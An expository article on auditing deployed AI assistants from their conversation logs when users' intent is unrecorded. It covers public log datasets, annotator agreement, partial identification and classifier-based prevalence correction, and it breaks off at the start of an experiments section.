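# Auditing deployed AI assistants from their query logs when users' intent cannot be observed

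## What an assistant's logs record and what they leave out

Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, keep logs of what users type and what the assistant answers. Auditors examine these logs to find out where the assistant went wrong, whom it hurt, and who used it for things the company forbids. But people seldom tell a chatbot why they are asking, so the logs usually leave out their intent.

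A user might ask an assistant, "How can I read the messages on another person's phone?" The user could be a father who has found out that a stranger is writing to his twelve-year-old, a man stalking his former girlfriend, a novelist writing about a detective, or a security trainer teaching office staff how phone spying works. If each of them types only the question, the logs will be identical except for the account and the time of day. If one of them adds an explanation, such as "it's my daughter's phone", the log will record it, but the company can't tell from the log whether it is true.

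### What is in the record

A provider's log records the user's messages and the assistant's replies, the time of each, the user's account, and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating the user gave. Many assistants now work as agents, carrying out steps with software tools. Their logs also include the commands they ran, the pages they opened, and the results.

Public collections hold less. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations, with the time, the user's country and state, some browser details and a hash of the user's internet address (a scrambled code that stands in for it). *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains another million, with the name of the model, the text, a language tag and the output of an automatic content filter. Visitors to the website where the second collection was gathered could vote on the replies, but the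 release leaves the votes out.

An assistant's logs record the purpose of a request only if the user states it. They identify users by account or internet address, which sometimes doesn't correspond to one person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which follows WildChat users over time by their hashed addresses, first drops 3,099 addresses that look like shared networks or show implausibly heavy use. These addresses account for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the collection. Hundreds of people with different purposes could share one of them and be counted as a single user. The logs also end when the conversation does, so they don't show whether a user who never writes back got what they needed or gave up.

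### Topic, task and intent; failure, harm and misuse

The phone question has a topic (phones, or perhaps privacy) and a task (explain how to do something). An annotator, a person or model that labels a conversation without having taken part in it, can usually work out both from the words. Intent is why the user asked, which here could be to protect a child, control a woman, finish a chapter or teach a class.

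In published figures, "intent" often means the task. OpenAI publishes monthly ChatGPT statistics called Signals, and their data dictionary includes an "interaction intent" label with the values asking, doing and expressing. All four phone users would be labeled "asking". OpenAI warns in the dictionary that a model inferred the labels and that users did not report them.

Another label in the same data comes closer to recording purpose. OpenAI has a language model judge whether each message is likely to be part of the user's work, and gives "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of one that is not. The same message would be work if a pharmacist typed it while serving a customer. The phone question is work for the novelist and the trainer but not for the father and the stalker, so either label would be wrong for two of the four. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues,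 2025) uses this label to report that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of consumer use. The growth is probably real, since a classifier with a steady error rate would still pick up a change that large, but the percentages themselves are less certain.

A failure is something the assistant did wrong, judged against a stated standard. A purpose-independent failure is one that an auditor can establish without knowing anything about the user. For example, a reply that recommends an app that does not exist fails all four users. A purpose-dependent failure depends on why the user asked. Working instructions for secretly installing spyware may suit the trainer but are a serious mistake with the stalker. A flat refusal is right for the stalker but fails the trainer. An auditor with only the log cannot tell whether a purpose-dependent failure took place.

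Harm is damage to the user or another person, and most of it happens outside the log. The woman whose messages the stalker reads never used the assistant. Failures do not always cause harm, and the invented app is a failure that does her some good. Misuse is use of the assistant for a purpose its provider forbids. Because misuse depends on purpose, the stalker is misusing the assistant even if it refuses him, while the trainer is not, even if someone later puts the class notes to bad use.

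Automatic content filters measure none of these things directly. When Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool over WildChat, 88.51% of the user messages it flagged were sexual. Some of those messages will count as misuse under one provider's rules but as ordinary fiction under another's.

### Where logs come from, and who is missing

Providers hold the most complete logs, and few outsiders have access to them. According to Anthropic (2026), independent researchers can either read the analyses that companies publish, often to answer the companies' own questions, or work with public datasets that lean towards casual use.

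The companies' analyses leave people out as well. Signals samples 100,000 messages a month. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, that sample omits users who give their age as under 18, users who opted out of having their messages train models, deleted conversations, and every account that OpenAI has deactivated or banned. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of how people use ChatGPT but awkward for an audit, because they remove the users OpenAI caught breaking its rules, children, and the conversations people regretted enough to delete.

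Two published sources on assistant use leave out business accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only plans that individuals manage. It excludes enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI says it probably understates business and technical use. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations (since renamed Anthropic Insights), also excludes Team, Enterprise and API users.

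Some businesses have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their conversations. Anthropic tried to narrow this gap in 2026 by requiring 30 days of retention for its Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company did this because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange by itself will miss it. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. In September 2026 the company announced a compromise in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, Anthropic's software scans them for serious misuse, and any warnings go to the customer's staff. Eligible customers would have zero retention until the system was ready. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*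 reports a similar policy at OpenAI a month earlier. Consumers have no such arrangement, since Anthropic already retains their conversations with Claude.

Zhao and colleagues built WildChat because outsiders could not get access to records like these. They put two free chatbots, running on OpenAI's models, on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. Users did not need an account, but they had to agree twice to the publication of their conversations. The first release runs from April 2023 to the end of April 2024 and covers 204,736 internet addresses. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) drew 37,845 Australian conversations from it, though it is unclear whether the people who had them resemble Australia's other ChatGPT users.

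There are good reasons to doubt that WildChat's users are typical of people who use AI assistants. Zhao and colleagues thought that most of them probably worked in or around IT, that readers of a few Reddit forums where the link had circulated were over-represented, and that anonymity attracted people who wanted to say things they would avoid on a site that required registration. *Trust No Bot* (2024) adds that the set-up may encourage people to bring sensitive or disallowed tasks. Consistent with this, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users had chosen to share.

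A few heavy users can also skew such figures greatly, so a share of conversations is a poor guide to the share of users. One jailbreak prompt in WildChat, a block of text meant to bypass the model's restrictions, appears 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites research in which such power users dominate WildChat more than they dominate a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot users.

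Anthropic ran into these skews in the spring of 2026, when it let three outside research groups each use Clio to study about 250,000 Claude conversations without reading them. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations.

The LMSYS collection has a different bias. It comes from a website where visitors compared 25 models between April and August 2023, and nearly half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B because it was the default. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions with many adversarial and explicit prompts. Zheng and colleagues also found groups of near-identical messages that they suspect a script submitted in batches. Someone who asks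 that website how to read another person's phone may well be testing whether the model will answer, so a tester is a fifth possible sender for the example.

Researchers have also gathered conversations that users published themselves. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for links that people had created with the share button on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, and collected 142,808 conversations. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of them, and only 946 come from Claude. The pages show different details depending on the product; only those from ChatGPT and Grok, for example, give the time of each message. Yan and colleagues point out that users who know researchers are watching may behave better than usual, whereas these users decided to share only afterwards. But people share conversations that they are proud of, or that amused or annoyed them,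 and someone who used an assistant for stalking is unlikely to share that conversation. The moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in *ShareChat*, less than half of WildChat's rate.

Donated histories are chats that people agree to give researchers, for example through ShareLM, an opt-in plug-in that Yan and colleagues mention. Donors know that somebody will read their chats, and people with something to hide can decline to take part. But a researcher who is in touch with donors can ask them what they wanted, which no other source allows.

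Court orders are another source of logs. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, OpenAI had to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that they are a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, again excluding business, education and API customers. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations that involved the publishers and produce only those, but a federal judge upheld the rejection of that offer in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The random sample is much better for measurement, because search results alone cannot show how common anything is among all conversations. In March 2026 a judge added 88 million output logs from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing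 protected texts, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) describes.

The 20 million logs may be the least skewed sample of consumer ChatGPT use that anyone outside OpenAI has held. Other researchers cannot get them just by asking. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the conditions that satisfied the court on privacy: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and imposing a protective order that governs how the parties use the material.

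### Why so few people may read them

Companies learned to be careful with query logs after the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries in August 2006. Some 650,000 users had typed the queries over three months, and a team at AOL had hoped that releasing them would help academic researchers. AOL had replaced the users' names with numbers, but the queries themselves contained Social Security numbers and medical conditions, as the San Mateo Daily Journal reported at the time.

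Within days, two reporters had found one of the users in AOL's file. In *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) traced searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people with the surname Arnold, and for homes sold in a particular subdivision to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. She recognised the searches when a reporter read some of them to her. AOL had already taken the file down, but copies were circulating. AOL's chief technology officer left and two other employees lost their jobs.

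People usually cite this case for its lesson about privacy, but it also shows that a log can mislead readers about a user's intent. Arnold's history included "hand tremors", "dry mouth", "bipolar" and "nicotine effects on the body", which made her look sick and worried. She told the reporters that she routinely looked up medical conditions for her friends. The nicotine search was for a friend who needed to stop smoking. The log revealed her identity, which AOL had tried to remove, but the reporters had to interview her to learn why she had made these searches.

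Chat logs give a reader more information than search queries do. The average user message in the first WildChat release is about 296 tokens, or word fragments, long, while a search is usually a few words. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details from the data, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that later studies still found sensitive details in it.

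### Reliability, validity and kappa

Since the log does not contain the user's purpose or the outcome, auditors work with labels. A person or a language model reads each conversation and marks it as, for example, harmful or harmless. Reliability is how far annotators agree with one another, and validity is how far their labels match the user's actual intent or the real outcome. Labels can be reliable without being valid. Suppose two annotators both assume that anyone who mentions a daughter's phone is a parent and that anyone who mentions a girlfriend's is a stalker. They will agree perfectly, but both will mislabel a stalker who writes "daughter" as harmless.

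The usual measure of reliability is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters a great deal when the thing being labeled is rare, as harm usually is. Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 conversations and each labels 50 as harmful, with no overlap. They disagree about 100 conversations and agree that the other 900 are harmless, so their observed agreement is 90%, which seems high.

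Two people who each label 5% of conversations "harmful" at random will both choose "harmful" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of conversations and "harmless" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so they will agree on 90.5% by chance. The annotators agreed on 90%, and they never agreed that a conversation was harmful. Their kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than random labelling.

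Kappa can also be low when raters mostly agree, if one label is rare. Yan and colleagues had a model list what users wanted in a set of conversations, and three of the researchers then checked 133 items on the list. They judged 96.24% of the items correct and all three gave the same verdict on 85.83%, but kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.21 to 0.53. Because they judged almost every item correct, the agreement expected by chance was very high, and a few disagreements lowered kappa sharply. Readers need to know the raw agreement, kappa and how common the label was.

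Two toxicity detectors can flag different messages and both be right most of the time. Zhao and colleagues ran Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool on WildChat. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages, OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05%, and both flagged only 3.73%. These figures imply that the tools agreed on about 93% of messages, with a kappa of roughly 0.49. The researchers read examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. Each tool missed much of what the other caught, so an auditor who relied on either one alone would have underestimated the rate of toxicity.

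In its 2025 study, OpenAI tested the classifiers behind its ChatGPT statistics against human labels on public WildChat conversations. According to a critical review, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, the test used 149 conversations, and the human annotators' agreement with each other (kappa) was 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for the quality of the interaction. Higher agreement on topic is possible, since two members of Yan's team reached 0.70 on 100 messages with a 24-category scheme. Whether an exchange went well for the user is much closer to what an auditor wants to know, but the annotators' agreement on that was barely better than chance. WildChat's users are anonymous, so nobody could ask them how the exchange went.

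## Theory: what can be inferred when intent is hidden

An auditor who is unsure of a result can label conversations more carefully or collect more of them. A larger sample reduces doubt that comes from having too few conversations, but sometimes the records would fit several different answers no matter how many the auditor had. Economists call this an identification problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) traces its formal study to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 asked which possibilities researchers could rule out if they had unlimited data.

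The same exercise is useful for logs, where we can ask what an auditor would not know even with a record of every conversation an assistant ever held.

### What unlimited logs would settle

With unlimited logs, an auditor could answer most questions about failures that do not depend on the user's purpose. To learn how often an assistant cites sources that do not exist, an auditor can draw replies at random and look up every source in a library catalogue. If 90 out of 1,000 replies contain an invented source, the estimated rate is 9%, give or take 1.8 percentage points. With 100,000 replies, the margin shrinks to about 0.2 points. The checkers will make some mistakes, but others can repeat the search and correct them.

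Purpose-dependent failures are harder to measure. With a million copies of the bare question about reading another person's phone, an auditor could calculate exactly how often the assistant answers it, but not how many of the answers and refusals were mistakes, because the logs don't show how many of the senders were stalkers. Estimating the number of mistakes requires information from outside the logs, such as a rough idea of how common stalkers are among people who ask, and even then the result is usually a range.

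An auditor can't determine from logs alone how much harm an assistant caused outside the conversation. Suppose the assistant tells 1,000 users to take too much of a common painkiller. The log is enough to establish that the advice is a purpose-independent failure, but it doesn't show who took the dose, so the number of people harmed could be anything from 0 to 1,000. If 12 of them later write that the dose made them ill, and they are right, the lower limit rises to 12 while the upper limit stays at 1,000. To say that the assistant caused an illness, the auditor would also have to know what the user would have done without its advice, and no log contains that. Interviews and hospital records can help, but the answer then comes from them, and the logs only help the auditor decide where to look.

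### Partial identification

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, began the systematic study of problems like these in 1989. His approach, partial identification, is to report the full range of answers that fit both the data and a stated set of assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, recommends starting with the data alone, then adding assumptions in steps and reporting how much each one narrows the range.

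Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 ambiguous requests, answers 700 and refuses 300. Suppose also that it ought to refuse malicious askers and answer everybody else. Let *a* be the number of malicious askers among the 700 who got an answer, and *r* the number among the 300 who got a refusal. Then:

wrongful answers = *a*

wrongful refusals = 300 − *r*

all errors = *a* + 300 − *r*

The log doesn't record *a* or *r*. Based on the log alone, *a* could be anything from 0 to 700 and *r* anything from 0 to 300, so the assistant may have been right every time or wrong every time.

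Now suppose that outside evidence, such as a survey of people who send these requests, puts the number of malicious askers between 10 and 100. At best, there are 100 and the assistant refused them all, so it made 200 wrongful refusals and no wrongful answers. At worst, there are 100 and it answered them all, so all 300 refusals and 100 of the answers were wrong. The assistant therefore made 200 to 300 wrongful refusals and 0 to 100 wrongful answers, or 200 to 400 errors in total.

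The auditor knows that at least two-thirds of the refusals were mistakes, without knowing any asker's intent. This follows entirely from the upper figure of 100. The lower figure of 10 doesn't change any of the three ranges. It only rules out cases with fewer than 10 malicious askers, in which nearly every refusal was wrong and nearly every answer was right.

More logs would not narrow the range. With 100,000 requests in the same proportions, the error rate could still be anywhere from 20% to 40%. Even if the auditor knew that exactly 50 askers were malicious, there could still be anywhere from 250 to 350 errors, because the auditor would not know which of the 50 got an answer.

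Further assumptions do narrow it:

| What the auditor assumes | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful answers | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the log | 0–300 | 0–700 | 0–1,000 |
| 10 to 100 askers are malicious | 200–300 | 0–100 | 200–400 |
| Also, malicious askers are at least as common among the refused as among the answered | 200–297 | 0–70 | 200–340 |
| Also, they are equally common in both groups | 270–297 | 7–70 | 304–340 |

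The last row suits requests with identical wording, where the assistant has no evidence of intent and its refusals are close to random. The row above it suits an assistant that has some skill at spotting bad intent. That assumption, though it seems safe, fails if malicious askers have learned to add a harmless explanation and honest ones have not bothered. The assistant would then refuse the wrong people more often than it would by chance. The more a researcher has to assume, the less credible the conclusion, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes the law and notes that it gives scientists no way to judge credibility.

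*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) addresses a similar problem with real data. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its people for the virus. Without assumptions about the other 99.5%, the test results barely narrowed the range of possible infection rates. Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to have had the virus than tested people, since people generally needed symptoms or a known contact to get a test. They also assumed that positive results were always right and that between 10% and 40% of those who tested negative had the virus. Together, these assumptions put the state's infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7%.

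A method that produces such a wide range can still be useful. In Italy, it showed that at most 8.6% of infected people had died, compared with 12.5% of confirmed cases.

### From flags to prevalence

Auditors may not have a survey like the one in the 1,000-request example. They often try to get such a figure from the logs instead, by running a classifier over them and counting what it flags. They want the prevalence, the true share of conversations with some property. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged.

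Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and gave the adjustment. Flags come from two places, the true cases that the classifier catches and the non-cases that it wrongly picks up:

flagged rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

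Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 2% of conversations as misuse and has a sensitivity of 80%. The answer then depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Prevalence | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0% | none |
| 98.5% | 0.64% | about a quarter |
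| 99% | 1.27% | about half |

At a specificity of 98.5%, a million conversations produce 20,000 flags, about 5,100 true and 14,900 false. The classifier is right about nearly every harmless conversation, but harmless conversations are so common that false flags outnumber true ones by almost three to one. At 98%, every flag is false. If the measured specificity were 97.5%, the formula would give a negative prevalence, which would mean that the measurement did not hold for these conversations.

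Distinguishing a specificity of 98.5% from one of 99% takes a lot of labelling. Suppose the auditor runs the classifier on 1,000 conversations known to be harmless and it leaves 985 unflagged. The 95% confidence interval for the specificity runs from about 97.7% to 99.3%, which is consistent with a prevalence anywhere from zero to about 1.6%. To estimate the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, the auditor would need about 57,000 harmless conversations.

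Epidemiologists faced this problem in a 2020 study of Covid-19 in Santa Clara County, California. About 1.5% of participants tested positive, and the test's false-positive rate in calibration was 0.5%. Each percentage-point reduction in the false-positive rate raised the estimated prevalence by about 1.3 points, much as in the classifier example. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) found that, after allowing for uncertainty about the test, the probability distribution for prevalence had a second peak at zero. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) also found zero statistically plausible, but rejected it partly because it defied common sense in a county of two million people. An auditor looking for a rare kind of misuse may have no such common-sense reason to reject zero.

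Online platforms face the same problem when they measure rare violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false and nearly doubles the measured share. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling model mainly to avoid false positives, and treats a sudden rise as suspect until somebody has checked it. Pinterest can measure its labeller's errors much more easily than someone auditing chat logs for intent can, because a specialist can usually tell whether an image breaks the written rules.

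### When an AI judge does the labelling

The classifier is now often an AI judge, a language model asked to assess a conversation, for example by checking it for failures. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the same algebra applies. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers commonly publish the judge's raw score without correcting it. In their example, a judge accepts 90% of correct replies but also 30% of incorrect ones. Its raw score is too high for any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for any model above that.

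Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that accounts for both the limited number of replies and the limited number of human labels used to measure the judge. In one of their cases, about 200 human labels are enough to keep the interval narrower than 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to compare models on a test where they get half the questions wrong, but too wide to measure misuse that occurs in 0.64% of conversations.

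*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the correction in use. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 whether pairs taken from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with trusted labels, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. They then used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. With only three mistakes in 94 dissimilar pairs, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%, and the researchers rightly included this uncertainty in their intervals. But the correction also works only if the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs, and none of the intervals account for the possibility that they vary.

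Every such estimate assumes that something stays constant between the conversations that people have checked and those they have not. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) compares two versions of this assumption. One is that the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and the other is that a flag stays equally likely to be true. They can give very different results. Suppose the flagged rate of the classifier with 98.5% specificity rises from 2% to 2.5%. If its error rates have not changed, prevalence has doubled from 0.64% to 1.27%. If flags are as likely to be true as before, prevalence has risen only to 0.76%. The auditor cannot tell from the logs alone which assumption is right and would have to label a fresh sample to find out.

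Comparisons between two assistants are riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so a small value magnifies every error in the numerator. On biology questions, this value was 0.38 for one judge when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when it graded answers from Gemma 3. One comparison on these questions, which used the same error rates for both models, confidently ranked the wrong model higher.

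An auditor who compares this year's logs with last year's could make the same mistake. Suppose the classifier flags 2% in both years, but its specificity has fallen from 99% to 98.5% because people now write about different things. Misuse has then halved, but an auditor who measured the classifier's accuracy only once will report no change.

### A few trusted labels and many cheap ones

Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of model labels with a small number of trusted ones. The auditor takes the model's average over the large set, then adds the average gap between trusted label and model label in the small set:

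estimate = average model label + average (trusted label − model label)

Suppose an AI judge reports invented sources in 12% of 100,000 replies. The auditor draws another 1,000 replies at random and has librarians check them. The judge flags 115 of these, and the librarians find invented sources in 90, including 85 that the judge flagged. The judge's rate in this sample is 2.5 points too high, so the auditor subtracts 2.5 points from 12% and estimates 9.5%. The librarians' findings alone would give 9%. The combined estimate is higher because the judge flagged a slightly smaller share of the sample (11.5%) than of the 100,000 replies (12%). Using the judge reduces the margin of error from about 1.8 points to 1.2. The librarians would have to check about 2,300 replies to get the same margin without it.

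The method works even with an inaccurate judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions merely fail to improve precision, as long as the judge was not trained on the data being analysed. Researchers commonly refine the method by multiplying the judge's labels by a number they tune. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), choosing this number well guarantees that the result is at least as precise as using the trusted labels alone.

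Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this correction needs trusted labels from the same population as the rest of the data. Lee and colleagues show that it can go wrong if the mix of cases differs between the labeled data and the rest, whereas their own method still works if the judge's error rates stay the same.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, warn that ignoring a judge's errors can seriously distort a study even when the judge is more than 90% accurate, because the errors are not random. For example, if a judge mistakes dark fiction for abuse, a country whose users write a lot of it will seem to have more abuse than it does.

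### When the trusted labels are guesses

Unlike librarians, who can find out whether a source exists, expert annotators can't find out from a log why somebody wrote a query. Treating their labels as trusted does not change this.

Suppose that 8% of the people who send a certain request are malicious. An AI judge marks 5% of the requests as malicious. Experts read a random sample and mark only 3%, because many of the malicious senders add an innocent explanation and the experts believe it. Prediction-powered inference will move the estimate from 5% to 3%, further from the true 8%. Paying for more expert labels will narrow the confidence interval around 3%. The method correctly estimates the share that the experts would have marked if they had read every request, but that share is lower than the share of senders who are malicious.

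The Rogan-Gladen correction fails in the same way, because the auditor measures sensitivity and specificity against the same labels. Medical researchers call this gold standard bias. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) examines a rapid Covid-19 test that its maker had checked against a laboratory test. The rapid test seemed to miss 8.3% of infections in interim results and 15.4% in final ones, but the laboratory test misses infections too. Assuming that the laboratory test catches 90% of infections and gives no false positives, Obradović calculated that the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9%.

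The rapid test looked more accurate than it was because both tests could miss the same patients. Judgments of intent are likely to have the same problem. An AI judge and a human expert read the same words, so a convincing lie will fool them both, and their agreement will make the judge seem accurate. Obradović could still calculate a range because other research had measured the laboratory test's errors. An auditor would need similar measurements of human readers' errors, which have to be made on text from people whose purposes the researchers know.

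Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that agreement among AI judges cannot replace trusted labels on its own. Even if five models from different companies all call a request malicious, their answers could be unrelated to the truth. The same holds for any pattern of answers, so without further assumptions any prevalence from 0% to 100% would fit. Adding models does not help unless something is known about how their errors are related. Independent errors would be enough, but Chen and colleagues do not assume independence, because models share training data and methods.

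Their remedy is outside evidence on how accurate the judges are, even if it gives only minimum figures. The limits are then:

lowest prevalence = (flagged rate + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity

highest prevalence = flagged rate / minimum sensitivity

If a classifier flags 2% of cases, and has a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 98.5%, the true prevalence is between 0.51% and 2.5%. Chen and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 responses that three older models had labelled for toxicity. Experts had found 65% of the responses toxic. Using cautious figures for the models' accuracy, the researchers got a range of 46.8% to 74.4%. When they recorded only how many models voted "toxic", and not which ones, the range widened to between 30.8% and 78.8%. Auditors should therefore store each model's verdict separately. All three models missed the same 14.2% of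 the toxic responses, so a unanimous "harmless" verdict does not prove that a response is harmless.

Egami and Shin's method needs no trusted labels if there are at least three imperfect labellers. The labellers' errors may have a common cause, such as a long or confusing text, as long as the researcher can measure that cause and adjust for it. This should work reasonably well for tone or topic, but intent poses a problem. If the researcher adjusts for only some features of the text, the labellers will still share errors caused by the rest, including the asker's lies. Adjusting for everything in the text would leave the labels with no further information about intent, because the models produced them from the text alone.

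Auditors can also mark unclear conversations as unclear. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models and three human coders. Recent models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another, and disagreed most on the texts that also divided the humans. They argue that human labels should therefore not automatically count as the truth. They propose counting every ambiguous text first as a no and then as a yes to get a range. If 60 of 1,000 requests are clearly malicious, 100 are ambiguous and the rest are clearly not malicious, the share of malicious requests is between 6% and 16%.

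This method reports disagreement honestly, but disagreement is a poor guide to hidden intent, because nobody will mark a request as ambiguous if its cover story convinces every reader. Nakamura and colleagues warn that overlooking ambiguous texts makes the range too narrow, and advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever a reader could defend another label. An auditor who followed this advice strictly when labeling intent would have to count almost every request as ambiguous, and the range would run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

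### Rare events

Auditors often care most about rare events, which a sample may miss entirely. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no cases in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. An auditor who reads 10,000 conversations and finds no cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.03%. For an assistant that handles 100 million conversations a day, that still allows up to 30,000 cases daily.

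The rule holds only if the reader would recognise every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who sees a count of zero to ask how thorough the search was. If readers spot only a fraction of cases (their sensitivity), the limit becomes 3 divided by the product of *n* and that fraction. For 10,000 conversations, the limit rises to about 0.04% with a sensitivity of 80%, and to 0.3% with a sensitivity of 10%. For harm that happens after the user has stopped typing, somebody who reads only the log may have a sensitivity close to zero, and then no number of conversations gives a useful limit.

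Conversations by the same person are also not independent. If the 10,000 conversations came from 500 users, it is safer to say that fewer than 0.6% of users are affected.

A provider that can scan all its logs avoids some of this. *Missing data as data* argues that a count of zero means more when it covers nearly the whole population: if 99% of a city's residents truthfully report no burglaries, burglary is at least rare. User complaints don't offer the same assurance. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators advise drug companies against estimating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. Thumbs-down ratings have the same weakness, since nobody knows what share of dissatisfied or injured users leave one.

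Stratified sampling makes better use of a limited number of readers by dividing the logs into groups by apparent risk and sampling the risky group more heavily. If 1,000 conversations in a million involve a serious failure, a random sample of 2,000 will contain two of them on average, and about one time in seven it will contain none. But suppose a classifier that needs little compute can flag 10,000 suspicious conversations that include 900 of the 1,000 failures. An auditor who reads a random 1,000 of the flagged conversations and 1,000 of the rest can expect to find about 90 failures.

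The sample now overrepresents failures, so the auditor has to weight the results. Each conversation from the suspicious group stands for 10, and each from the rest stands for 990. Ninety cases from the suspicious group therefore represent 900. The standard error of the estimated rate falls from about 0.07 percentage points to 0.03, as if the auditor had read more than four times as many conversations at random. A poor classifier doesn't bias the estimate, because it only affects which conversations the auditor reads. Pinterest uses a continuous version, in which each item's chance of selection depends on its views and its risk score. Dobi and colleagues report that this puts 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample for the same labelling budget. In their simulations, relying too heavily on the risk score made the estimates less precise again, because a few items that were unlikely to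 be selected carried very large weights.

The remaining doubt is mostly about the 990,000 conversations that looked safe. If the auditor reads 1,000 of them and finds nothing, the rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three. That is almost 3,000 cases, more than three times as many as in the suspicious group. Reading more conversations can lower this limit for invented sources, but not for stalkers with a good cover story, whose conversations look as safe to the reader as they did to the classifier.

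## Experiments: can a reader tell why someone asked?

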